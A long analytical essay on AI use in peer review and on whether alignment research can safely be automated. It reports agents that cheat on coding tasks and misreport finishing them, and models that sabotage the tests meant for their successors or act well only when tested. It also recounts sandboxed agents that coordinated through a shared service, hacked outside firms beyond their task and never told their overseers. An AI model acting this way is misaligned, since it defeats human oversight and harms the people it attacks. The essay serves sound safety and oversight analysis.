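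Recht considers the whole exercise absurd, arguing that reviewing at a conference with more than 33,000 submissions is already so unreliable that there is little trust left to protect. Recht also mocks the survey, with some justification. Even if the 74 people who answered were typical, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. Recht's broader objection is that each new rule makes reviewing more mechanical, and mechanical work is what language models do best. Recht suggests that researchers may have to fix this by organising themselves in new ways.

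These arguments are partly about different things. Reviewers who agreed not to use AI and then used it broke their word, even if reviewing is unreliable and the survey was poor. But the organisers' defence is a reason to enforce an agreement, not a reason to choose this one, because a conference could enforce a better rule in the same way.

The penalty was also severe, because it fell on co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. Recht expects ICML to accept 20 to 25 percent of submissions, so if the 497 papers were typical, it would have accepted about 100 to 125 of them. Their authors can still submit them elsewhere.

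The organisers enforced the policy against hundreds of people, so Baumann and colleagues go too far when they call it impossible to enforce. But nobody knows how many violations the organisers missed, so the 1 percent figure doesn't show that most reviewers complied.

### Conference policies in 2026

Other conferences have made very different choices:

| Conference | Policy on AI in reviewing |
|---|---|
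| FAccT 2025 | Reviewers may not use AI for the core tasks |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Reviewers may not use AI for the core tasks |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewers take part in a randomised experiment with AI assistance |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviewers may use AI to write reviews, and the organisers use it to screen papers |
| ICML 2026 | Some reviewers may not use AI at all, and others may use it but not to assess papers or write reviews |
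| AAAI 2026 | The organisers add a labelled AI review to the human ones |
| EMNLP 2026 | Only authors see the AI reviews, which don't affect decisions |

Baumann and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the field has not agreed on what to automate. They also cite a survey in which 56 percent of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. NeurIPS changed from a prohibition to a randomised experiment in one year. A conference can change course fairly easily because it writes new rules for each meeting, whereas arXiv runs continuously and has no natural date for a rule to end.

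Policies for authors are more permissive. ICML lets authors use AI for research and writing but rejects papers that contain hidden instructions for AI reviewers. arXiv also permits AI as a research tool if authors disclose it.

### Timing and enforcement

ICML told reviewers the rules before they began, so nobody could complain of a retroactive penalty. But the rules came after the problem was already known, since researchers had found AI text in conference reviews by 2024. arXiv gave much less notice of its cap, which took effect the day it was announced.

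Disclosure rules for authors are a better example of acting early, and most authors seem to have ignored them. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. About 70 percent of journals had adopted rules requiring authors to disclose AI use, but only about 0.1 percent of the papers, or roughly 75, disclosed any. If just a tenth of the papers involved AI use that should have been disclosed, only about one in a hundred of those complied.

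Lu and colleagues explain that honest authors risk stigma and gain nothing, while those who stay silent seldom face consequences. ICML could punish its reviewers because many of them had also submitted papers. These differences in enforcement seem to matter more than whether a rule was made a year or two earlier. However, the rules also covered different behaviour at different venues, so comparing them can't show how much timing alone matters.

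arXiv could have learned more by introducing the cap in some categories a few months before others. It could then have compared how long papers waited and how many sound ones the cap held back. The 2025 restriction still allows a comparison of this kind, because it applies only to computer science. Researchers could look at changes in physics and mathematics over the same months, although they would need to allow for the faster growth in computer science.

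arXiv's experience gives some support to people who would wait before making rules, since it was able to impose a cap quickly when it wanted one. But it had not published the information that would show whether its rules were well chosen, such as how many papers of each kind moderators rejected and how long they spent on them. Munger's advice to journals, to start collecting data now so that they can adapt their policies later, applies to arXiv as well.

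### Certifying what a person contributed

Lu and colleagues would change what publication certifies by having reviewers judge separately whether a result meets the field's standards and whether a person made a real contribution to it. Publication currently certifies both, they argue, but agents can now produce work that meets the standards without such a contribution.

Reviewers would first decide whether a paper is sound, regardless of who or what wrote it. They would then grade its contribution by asking what the best available agent could have done when the author submitted it:

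- Category A means that an agent could have produced the contribution from the earlier literature and a statement of the problem.
- Category B means that a person made an identifiable judgment that agents handle poorly.
- Category C means that a person questioned something the field took for granted, in a way that agents can't yet do reliably.

Suppose an agent finds that the link between social media use and depression is weaker among teenagers in some countries. Reporting this difference would be Category A. If a researcher then suspected that the link only looks weaker because stigma makes those teenagers less willing to admit to symptoms on the questionnaire, that insight would be Category B. Lu and colleagues give the theory of cognitive dissonance, which challenged the behaviourism of the 1950s, as an example of Category C. The grades don't measure value, so a large replication in Category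 A can be more useful than a Category C idea that turns out to be wrong.

The "benchmark slots" are meant to show reviewers what agents can do, which they need to know to assign these grades. A field's editorial board would choose a set of research problems, and an independent body would run the best agents on them, perhaps every quarter. The venue would publish the best results in reserved slots, with full details of how the agents produced them. A reviewer could then compare a new submission with recent agent work in the same field.

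The calibration database would keep these results for each field and period. If someone later disputed a Category C grade from 2026, investigators could check it against what agents produced that year. Lu and colleagues would not downgrade old papers just because newer agents could write them.

The proposal has internal problems. Lu and colleagues say that a Category C insight can be certified only in retrospect, because most reviewers would at first consider it poorly supported. But reviewers are supposed to assign the grade when the paper arrives. The framework is also meant to rely as little as possible on authors' honesty, but Category B depends on authors explaining which judgment they made, and an agent could invent a convincing explanation.

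No one has tried the rules with real reviewers. Lu and colleagues applied them to two made-up submissions, one fully automated and one based on an idea from an earlier workshop abstract. These examples show how the rules would apply, but not whether two reviewers would give the same grade.

Some steps are nevertheless easy. A single editor could add a question to the review form asking whether the best available agent could have produced the contribution. Without a benchmark, the answers would be partly guesswork, but they would show how often reviewers disagree. An editor could also put the question on only half the forms, to see whether it changes reviewers' recommendations.

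Lu and colleagues also suggest that a venue could spend money on training reviewers instead of on software that detects AI text. The low disclosure rate is weak support for this, because it shows that authors don't volunteer the information, not that detectors fail. A conference chair could pilot benchmark slots for one year with the parent society's backing. The database would need several institutions and continuing funding.

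Lu and colleagues claim that early choices about which fields and languages to include in the database will shape which ones are well served "a decade out". They offer no evidence that the effect would last that long, and their own framework gives a reason to doubt it. They say that a benchmark even twelve months old would make reviewers too generous with Category C. If researchers in tropical medicine joined in 2029, they could have an up-to-date benchmark within months. They would lack records from 2026 to 2028, but reviewers of new papers wouldn't need those.

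Early choices could still last for other reasons. Funders may prefer to expand databases that people already use, and the first fields to join would have problem sets and trained staff in place. Current agents also work better in English, so the first organisers may find other languages harder to include. Lu and colleagues are right to worry about this, but the organisers could reduce the risk by including a few neglected fields and languages in the first round.

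The better reason to start soon is that results not saved now may be impossible to recreate later, as with other evaluation records. Newer models may also have learned from the papers in dispute. Saving some agents' results in a few fields would cost little and wouldn't commit any journal to the three grades.

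## Whether AI safety research can afford to wait

A conference can replace a bad reviewing policy the next year, but some mistakes in AI safety research could be much harder to undo. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, its developer may deploy it before anyone finds the error. Safety research may therefore need better checking soon, even if other sciences can wait.

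### The plan to automate alignment research

AI companies hope that agents will do much of their alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow by comparison. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe a typical version of this plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026).

First, a company builds agents that can write code and run experiments, and confirms that they aren't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. The agents then help gather evidence about whether the next generation of agents would scheme. People combine this evidence into an overall assessment of how likely the new agents are to be unsafe. If the risk looks low enough, the company puts the new agents to work, and they help assess the generation after that. People hand over more of the research each time, eventually including the overall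 assessment.

AI companies have already handed a good deal of their work to AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic merged in November. AI also does most of the monitoring. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand. Staff read about 50 of those flagged, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. These figures are for monitoring of harmful behaviour, so they don't show how carefully researchers read the results agents give them. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

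### Why the results are hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues call a research task "crisp" if experts can agree on whether someone has done it correctly, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Anyone can see whether a photo contains a bus, even if they can't say how they know. Fuzzy tasks are worrying when human judgment of them is systematically flawed, because people then tend to make the same mistakes, so adding reviewers doesn't help much.

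Alignment research has many tasks of this kind because nobody can safely measure how a new system behaves in situations where it could do serious harm. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal workings, and then have to judge what the results mean for the new system. People who work on making AI more capable have an easier time because they can usually train a model, check its benchmark scores and try again.

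Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to spot. The most persuasive is that developers train agents on human feedback, which teaches them to produce work people approve of. This training removes the kinds of mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the kinds they miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might not think to look for that. Copies of one model are likely to repeat each other's errors, and they can produce so much work that reviewers have to rush. Later agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow. They may also invent their own measures of alignment, and a flawed measure would affect all the research that uses it.

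There is good evidence that current agents produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 percent of samples. But the companies caught these cases, so the figures don't show that reviewers would miss similar errors in research. Experiments by Luo and colleagues are more relevant, because their AI critic couldn't detect faults in agents' papers without seeing the logs and code.

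### Whether a mistake could be permanent

Scientists often recover from bad judgment. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment research, the decisive test may be releasing the AI system, and a failure then could be catastrophic.

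A misaligned system might also make the mistake harder to correct. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with the wrong goals influences the training of its successor or sabotages the tests that would have exposed those goals. The successor would then have the same problem and be more capable.

So far, people have been able to contain the damage. Pistillo and colleagues classify this year's incidents, in which companies' internal agents tried to hack outside firms and government websites, as "bounded" losses of control, meaning that people can contain them, though perhaps at great cost. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because their intentions often appear in their reasoning. The argument about permanent mistakes therefore applies mainly to more capable systems, though nobody knows how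 much more capable they would have to be. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes may leave little margin for error if the methods suddenly stop working.

### Ten tests that share an assumption

Even if every study of a new system is sound, researchers can combine the studies badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a system isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

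Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a company has ten safety tests. A safe system always passes each test, and an unsafe one passes half the time. Before testing, the system is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If the tests are independent, an unsafe system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. The probability that a system with ten passes is unsafe is then

(1/1024)/(1 + 1/1024) ≈ 0.1%.

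Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all ten tests measure nothing, perhaps because the system can tell when someone is testing it and behaves well until the test is over. An unsafe system's chance of passing all ten is then 0.05 + 0.95/1024, or about 0.051, and the probability that the system is unsafe is

0.051/(1 + 0.051) ≈ 4.8%.

The risk is almost 50 times as high, although the test results are the same. Adding 90 more tests of the same kind would still leave the risk at about 4.8 percent. One extra test that didn't share the assumption would reduce it to about 2.5 percent, even if unsafe systems also passed that test half the time.

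Dung and Mai point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that every alignment technique can fail under some conditions, so the safety community increasingly relies on several at once. Combining techniques gives much less protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

The company could check its assumption by giving the ten tests to a model it had trained to misbehave. If the tests worked, this model would almost certainly fail at least one. If it passed all ten, the chance that the tests measure nothing would rise from 5 to about 98 percent, and the original system would again be almost as likely to be unsafe as safe. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed a similar check, because they did not distinguish companies' production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, such as Hacker-Opus.

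Nobody knows what number to use in place of the 5 percent. Some shared assumptions are easy to identify, as when two papers use the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues expect others to be unknown. An assumption can also be true of one generation of agents and false of the next. A company could simplify the calculation by having an agent choose a few key papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

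### Carlsmith's more hopeful account

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at safely building an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Its work would be of roughly the quality that people already produce, so it should be easier for them to evaluate than the work of a superintelligence.

People could evaluate research in two ways. A physicist, for example, can judge a string theory textbook by reading it and checking its claims. Someone who doesn't know string theory can still ask who wrote and reviewed it. Carlsmith calls the first approach output-focused and the second process-focused, and expects people to need both.

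For AI agents, a process-focused evaluation could start with tasks that people can still check. Researchers might train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it also does well on harder ones. If it does, that is some evidence that it will do well on problems too hard for them to check. They could also examine the model's internal workings to find out what it is trying to do.

These methods could fail with a scheming model, which might behave well on exactly the tasks people can check. People also have fewer of the usual reasons to trust an agent's work than a colleague's. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) notes that social norms and institutions don't yet constrain AI systems.

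Carlsmith is most hopeful about experimental work. People have a fairly good record of evaluating sciences such as physics and biology, where they can test ideas against data or check the mathematics. Much alignment research is similar, and in some ways easier, because researchers can look inside a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed. People have a much worse record in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, where they mostly have to argue about ideas because they can't test them in time. Carlsmith calls alignment work of this kind "conceptual".

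Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental work first, then use it to find better ways to check the conceptual work. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialties would try to reproduce the results with the model's help, using different methods to check what it tells them. Researchers could then compare the physicists' success rates to learn which methods work when people can't judge the answer themselves.

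Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is optimistic for similar reasons. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment, and that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does and ask models to replicate the most interesting results many times. But Leike says that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. A reader argues in a reply on the same page that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this may not happen if one model does most of the research. If so, having the same model replicate a result many times could repeat its mistake.

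Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. He accepts that a flawed safety assessment might leave no second chance, and that writing one is partly conceptual work, because it requires combining many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. This step went wrong in the example of the ten tests. They differ more on whether people can manage it for the first human-level automated researchers. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can, without major conceptual advances. The successes of automated alignment research so far don't settle the matter. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten known failures, cite Bowkis and colleagues in warning that these results may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise.

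### Preparing for agents that don't exist yet

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research argues for starting with the parts of safety work that current models can do. Hobbhahn distinguishes between automating procedures that people have designed and automating research itself, including the ideas. In 2025 Hobbhahn thought AI was ready for many tasks of the first kind but doubted it was ready for the second.

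For example, a safety team might want to use each new model to monitor other models. Before the model arrives, the team can prepare tests of whether it deliberately underperforms, would collude with the models it monitors, or is badly misaligned. If the model passes, the team can start using it straight away instead of first spending months designing tests. Hobbhahn also wants researchers to develop measures of progress in advance, because they may later have little time to choose between thousands of proposals from automated researchers, and some of those proposals may be attempts to game the measures.

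Hobbhahn accepts the main premise of the case for waiting, and expects AI systems as good as top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. But those systems need to be safe when they arrive, so Hobbhahn wants each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Better AI may also do little to speed up some of the preparation, such as improving physical security, changing a company's habits or persuading its managers to set aside computing power for safety.

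The ICML 2026 position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* criticises what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment, that more capable AI will make alignment research more productive just as the risks grow. Some researchers and forecasters who accept this claim expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the main obstacles are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

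Suppose that 30 percent of the time in a typical research project goes on steps that better AI can't speed up, such as getting approval and agreeing on what to do next. Even if agents did everything else instantly, projects would be only 3.3 times as fast, and a six-month critical period would produce 20 months' worth of research at today's pace. If the time those steps take had been halved before the period began, it would produce 40 months' worth. But nobody seems to have measured the real share, and it probably varies a great deal between projects.

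The same arithmetic gives companies a reason to remove people from the process. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude spends about 80 percent of its sessions waiting for human input. Removing all of that waiting could make the sessions five times as fast. A company under competitive pressure may therefore drop even a good check if it takes too long.

### Do high stakes justify community review now?

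Errors in safety research could do serious harm, but this makes it urgent to set up reviews only if companies will use new systems without waiting for better evidence. If companies reliably waited, reviewers could take as long as they needed. Pistillo and colleagues think competition makes companies likely to go ahead anyway, and report that companies expect agents to develop their own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

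Reviewers must also be able to find the errors. Bowkis and colleagues consider ways to improve human judgment, including better training for judges, better software for reading agents' work, and adversarial review. They call these "likely to be insufficient" because the problem lies in human judgment itself.

They look mainly to two other remedies. The first is to train agents on tasks people can check, in the hope that the agents will also do well on tasks people can't check. Researchers would need to predict when this works, because they can't directly measure success on those tasks. The second is *scalable oversight*, in which AI helps people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. In one version, two AI systems debate a claim and a person decides who is right about a single disputed step. This works better for a chain of deductions, where one false step breaks the argument, than for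 a safety assessment, which combines many uncertain findings that may share assumptions.

A weak review could even do harm if people trusted it too much. Suppose the company in the earlier example won't release a system unless the risk is below 2 percent. It estimates the risk at 4.8 percent and asks an outside panel to review the evidence. The panel never objects to a safe system, and in this case it finds nothing wrong. If the panel catches 80 percent of unsafe systems, the risk falls to about 1 percent. If it catches only 20 percent, the risk is still 3.9 percent. A company that believed the panel caught 80 percent when it caught only 20 percent would release a system it would otherwise have held back.

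Outside review is still worth pursuing. Reviewers who don't share the company's methods and assumptions may provide the equivalent of the eleventh test, which was more useful than another 90 tests of the usual kind. But they would need to run their own tests or question the theory behind the existing ones. If they only reread the company's evidence with help from the company's model, they would probably miss the same things the company did.

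Outsiders also need to know how much work the companies have handed over to agents. Pistillo and colleagues say that companies disclose this only voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own measures. They want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a minimum standard for these disclosures, so that companies report how much reviewing and decision-making they have left to agents. A journal or conference can't obtain that information by changing its own review process.

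The research that Bowkis and colleagues recommend also requires some shared infrastructure. They suggest giving agents the notes, code and logs of finished research projects and comparing how well they continue the work with how well people do. They also suggest having non-experts and agents solve problems that researchers have already solved, under different review methods, to see which methods lead to correct results. The solutions can't be in the agents' training data, so researchers would have to save the logs of new projects and keep adding those projects to the collection, as with benchmark questions.

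Another of their suggestions would help companies decide how far to trust a review. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would look for them with the help of agents. The company in the example could then base its decision on the share of planted errors the second team found, though real errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

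## Whether early infrastructure will fit later agents

Several of peer review's assumptions about people already fail for agents. Rules based on how agents behave in 2026 may also fail for the agents of 2029.

### What human review takes for granted

Peer review relies on each participant having a lasting identity. A researcher who fakes data can lose a reputation that took years to build. But an operator can delete a discredited agent and start a copy under a new name, so a ban or reputation score attached to the agent's account has little effect. Zong and Zhang suggest a way to hold operators accountable, as Törnberg wants, without exposing everyone's name. A consortium would link each contribution to a verified person, who could then sign it publicly, use a stable pseudonym, delay disclosure, or leave their name with a third party that reveals it only under agreed conditions. A ban would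 then apply to any new agent that person runs.

Reviewers also assume that the author has checked the work. This was reasonable when a paper took months to write. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira describe giving groups of coding agents a topic, tools and access to the literature, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents wrote notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimate that a full review would take them months. If they submitted the rest now, the referees would be the first people to check it.

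Referees often don't look for mistakes that they expect authors to have caught. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025 and reports that three to five experts reviewed each paper without catching them. It recommends checking that every cited work exists, that its authors and title match, and that its identifier leads to the right paper, then having a person look at anything suspicious. Software can do most of this. For mistakes that software can't find, a journal could ask authors to state which results they have checked themselves.

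The effort needed to produce a paper will limit output for longer in some fields than in others. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) cites systems that write workshop-level papers for under $15 each, but points out that physical experiments haven't sped up to match. A chemistry journal could therefore rely on effort to limit submissions for longer than a machine-learning conference could, at least if the journal can tell whether the experiments took place.

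Another weak assumption is that reviewers err independently. Even different models often share errors, so a rule that requires three votes out of five can fail even if every reviewer follows it. A journal may need to replace some of the votes with direct checks, such as rerunning the code.

Referees also need arguments they can follow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had produced a proof that a smooth external force can make the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, break down in finite time. The agents took 88 hours, and formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about it later that month, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report or confirmed that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

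Outside mathematics, the full record of an agent's work may be unreadable. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that people could lose effective oversight if they relied mainly on such records. It suggests storing the record separately from what is presented to readers. Software could then explain a result in as much detail as each reader needs, and save some explanations so that people can cite the same version. An explanation might be wrong or flattering, so each statement would need a link to the evidence behind it.

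Finally, journals accept, reject and retract whole papers. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) would replace the paper with a package of four linked parts: the claims and how they depend on each other, the code, the history of failed experiments and abandoned ideas, and the raw evidence. A paper would be just one summary of the package. Each claim in the package has its conditions, its current status and a description of what would disprove it. Tags show whether a person supplied an item, a model proposed it or software ran it. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) builds on this format by adding a check to each claim that a program can run.

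Suppose an agent claims that a method raises accuracy by at least two points on three datasets. A checking program reads the result files and finds a gain of only one point on the third. The journal can then mark that claim as failed and flag any claims that depend on it, without retracting the rest of the work. However, the program can't assess whether the datasets were a sensible choice, and an agent could write a check that its own claim would easily pass.

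Ma proposes a smaller change, which keeps the paper and adds a blueprint beside it. If the blueprint format works badly, journals can drop it and still have papers that people know how to read. Monperrus's *Designing a Scientific System Ready for AI Generated Papers* proposes an intermediate change, a preprint server for AI-written papers that records the model, the software around it and any people who guided or validated the work.

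### Agents that were meant to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI's mistaken belief that it had isolated the agents that later attacked Hugging Face undermined an evaluation. The agents could reach a shared service from their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they ran, and they used it as a message board to coordinate.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies was outside their assignment, but most continued. One cited its peers doing the same as a reason. None of the roughly 1,200 agents told OpenAI, and investigators found only a handful that considered doing so.

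Adding more reviewing agents of the same kind is a poor way for a journal to ensure that at least one would report collusion. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had just a 1 percent chance of alerting OpenAI, the probability that none would do so would have been about 6 in a million. Either each agent's chance was far lower or, more likely, the agents influenced each other and shared the same tendencies.

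These agents were taking a hacking test, and at least one thought its task was impossible, so agents that review papers may behave better. Still, to make reviewers independent, a journal would have to block the connections between them and keep the logs where they can't edit them, because separate accounts and instructions not to talk aren't enough. It would also have to retest this separation with each new model, because newer agents may escape a sandbox that contained earlier ones.

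### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the general problem in 1980. People can control a technology in its early stages, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it have formed.

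Both sides of the dispute can use this argument. Supporters of building first can apply it to research agents and say that rules for them should be set before laboratories depend on them. Those who would wait can apply it to the review system, whose rules are also hard to change once people have adapted to them.

Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite Collingridge's dilemma and neglect the remedies he proposed with it. He wanted decision-makers to keep several options open, rather than act early or wait, and to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. If they couldn't tell in advance how much a correction would cost, they should choose something with low fixed costs. He distrusted projects such as nuclear power, which have long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure.

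By this standard, a conference that asks authors to submit their agents' logs takes little risk, because it can drop the requirement the next year. A single worldwide system for grading agents' contributions would be much riskier. But small, flexible projects give up economies of scale, and a record of checks is more useful when everyone contributes to the same one. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge didn't explain how to identify the people a decision affects or how to give them influence over it. The people affected by review rules include readers who rely on the results, as well as editors and authors.

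### Lock-in and the dispute over its examples

Economists have studied why people sometimes keep using a worse standard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the most famous example. The QWERTY layout reduced jamming on an early typewriter, and the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 of these machines at the start of the 1880s. Then people began teaching touch-typing on QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the layout was dominant, although newer typewriters no longer needed it.

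David identifies three causes. First, the parts of the system had to match, since a typist's training was useful only on the right keyboard. Second, the layout became more valuable as more people used it. Third, typists couldn't easily undo their training, while manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. In research, software is probably the easy part to change. Reviewers' habits and universities' hiring criteria are more like the typists' training.

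W. Brian Arthur showed with a simple model how such a process can lead to a bad result. In the numbers Puffert gives for it in *Path Dependence*, the first adopter of technique A gets a payoff of 10, while the first adopter of B would get only 4. After 90 adoptions of the same technique, the payoff is 19 for A and 31 for B. If newcomers consider only what they would get today, they all choose A, and B never gets the 30 adoptions it needs to start overtaking A. Conferences could make the same mistake by adopting a format for agents' logs that is easy to use now but leaves out what later reviewers will need.

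The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute both the model and the examples. They argue that people with some foresight can coordinate on the better option, or a company that owns it can sell it cheaply at first and recover the money later. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis 1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for such large gains was dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert mentions another expert's estimate of about 10 percent, but accepts that switching would cost more than it gained.

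Another popular example, the victory of VHS over Betamax video recorders, is also weak. Liebowitz and Margolis presented substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better system for consumers. VHS tapes were longer, and early Betamax tapes couldn't hold a whole American football game.

Britain's small coal wagons are a better example. They stayed in use until the mid-twentieth century, although one historian estimates that larger wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. Coal mines and other businesses owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them or to pay high compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they replaced a large proportion of the wagons. The small wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. Another historian has defended the small wagons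 as efficient, but used a much smaller estimate of the savings that assumed ownership and regulation would stay the same.

Review credits could create a similar problem if operators demanded compensation for the credits they had saved. If credits expired after a year, operators would have fewer to claim for.

Railways are also an argument against waiting too long to agree on a standard. The standard gauge, or distance between the rails, comes from the mine tramway where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Many engineers today would prefer a wider one, but Puffert thinks the variety of gauges has caused much more inefficiency than Stephenson's choice. North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s, and Spain still has its own because conversion would cost about $5 billion. If every conference develops its own log format, researchers could end up with several incompatible standards.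 Agents should make it easy to translate between formats, but they can't recover information that was never recorded.

### A two-period comparison

An invented example can combine the risk of a bad fit with the risk of lock-in. Suppose a journal can build a review system now or wait until more capable agents arrive. Building costs C. A system built now yields a benefit b1 before the new agents arrive and b2 afterwards if it still fits, which has probability p. A journal that waits builds a system that fits, but it loses a share d of b2 because it starts late. Waiting is therefore worth

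W = (1 − d)·b2 − C.

If the early system turns out not to fit, the journal can replace it, and the replacement is also worth W. But with probability L the journal is locked in and gets no further benefit. Building now is worth

b1 − C + p·b2 + (1 − p)·(1 − L)·W.

This is more than W when

b1 + p·d·b2 > (1 − p)·(C + L·W).

The left side is what the journal gains by starting early, and the right side is the expected loss from a bad fit, including the wasted work and the chance of being stuck with it.

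Let C = 3, b1 = 1, b2 = 10, d = 0.3 and p = 0.5. Then W is 4, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 1.5 + 2L. Building now wins if L is below 0.5 and loses if it is above. Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers:

| Change to the example | When building now wins |
|---|---|
| None | L below 0.5 |
| Building costs half as much (C = 1.5) | L below 0.64 |
| The early design is more likely to fit (p = 0.7) | Always |
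| The early design is less likely to fit (p = 0.3) | Never |
| Delay loses more of the later benefit (d = 0.6) | Always |
| A late design also has a 20 percent chance of not fitting | Always |

The journal could also make its system easier to replace, for instance by giving each rule an expiry date. If this reduced L from 0.8 to 0.2, the value of building now would rise from 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 4 for waiting. The journal should then be willing to spend up to 0.6, a fifth of the building cost, on making the system replaceable.

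The last row of the table tests the assumption most favourable to waiting, that a journal will know what to build once the new agents arrive. Gusev and Bernal Neira give a good reason to doubt it. Models change within months but institutions take years, so a policy designed around today's models will take effect after newer ones have replaced them. A journal that waits until 2028 will have the same problem with the models of 2030.

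Nobody has measured p or L for a real journal, and both surely differ between parts of the infrastructure. For agents' logs, which are hard to recreate later, d is close to 1. L is probably low for a reviewer's prompt, which an editor can change in an afternoon, and much higher for a credit system in which operators have saved credits.

### Parts that should last and parts that won't

Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that when a study finds that a model can't do something, the finding applies to that model on that date. A finding that a model can do something lasts longer, because later models usually can too. Infrastructure that depends on what agents can't do is therefore likely to go out of date first.

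Detectors of AI-written text are an example of early infrastructure that may not fit later agents. They work only while AI writing differs from human writing, and developers have to keep adjusting them to new models. Even a perfect detector would become less useful as honest researchers adopted AI. If 95 percent of sound papers contained AI text, an editor would learn almost nothing about a submission's quality by finding AI text in it.

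Prompts written for a particular model won't last long either. *ADAPT* (2026) cites studies in which AI reviewers' judgments varied and depended on the wording of the prompt. An editor who has spent weeks adjusting a prompt for one model may have to start again with the next. The editor's test set of papers with known errors is more useful than the prompt, because it can also be used to test the new prompt.

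Fixed score thresholds go out of date when authors learn how to raise their scores. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, AI restyling raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. Suppose AI reviewers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and 30 percent of papers reach the acceptance threshold. If every author used restyling and gained 0.45 points, 47 percent would reach it without any improvement in the research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a more extreme result, in which agents fabricated papers without running any experiments and some AI review systems accepted up to 82 percent of them. A journal that uses scores should regularly reset its threshold using papers whose quality it already knows.

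Records of origin should stay useful much longer, even as the list of details to record grows. Readers will want to know who ran an agent, which model it used and what software it executed, however capable the agent was.

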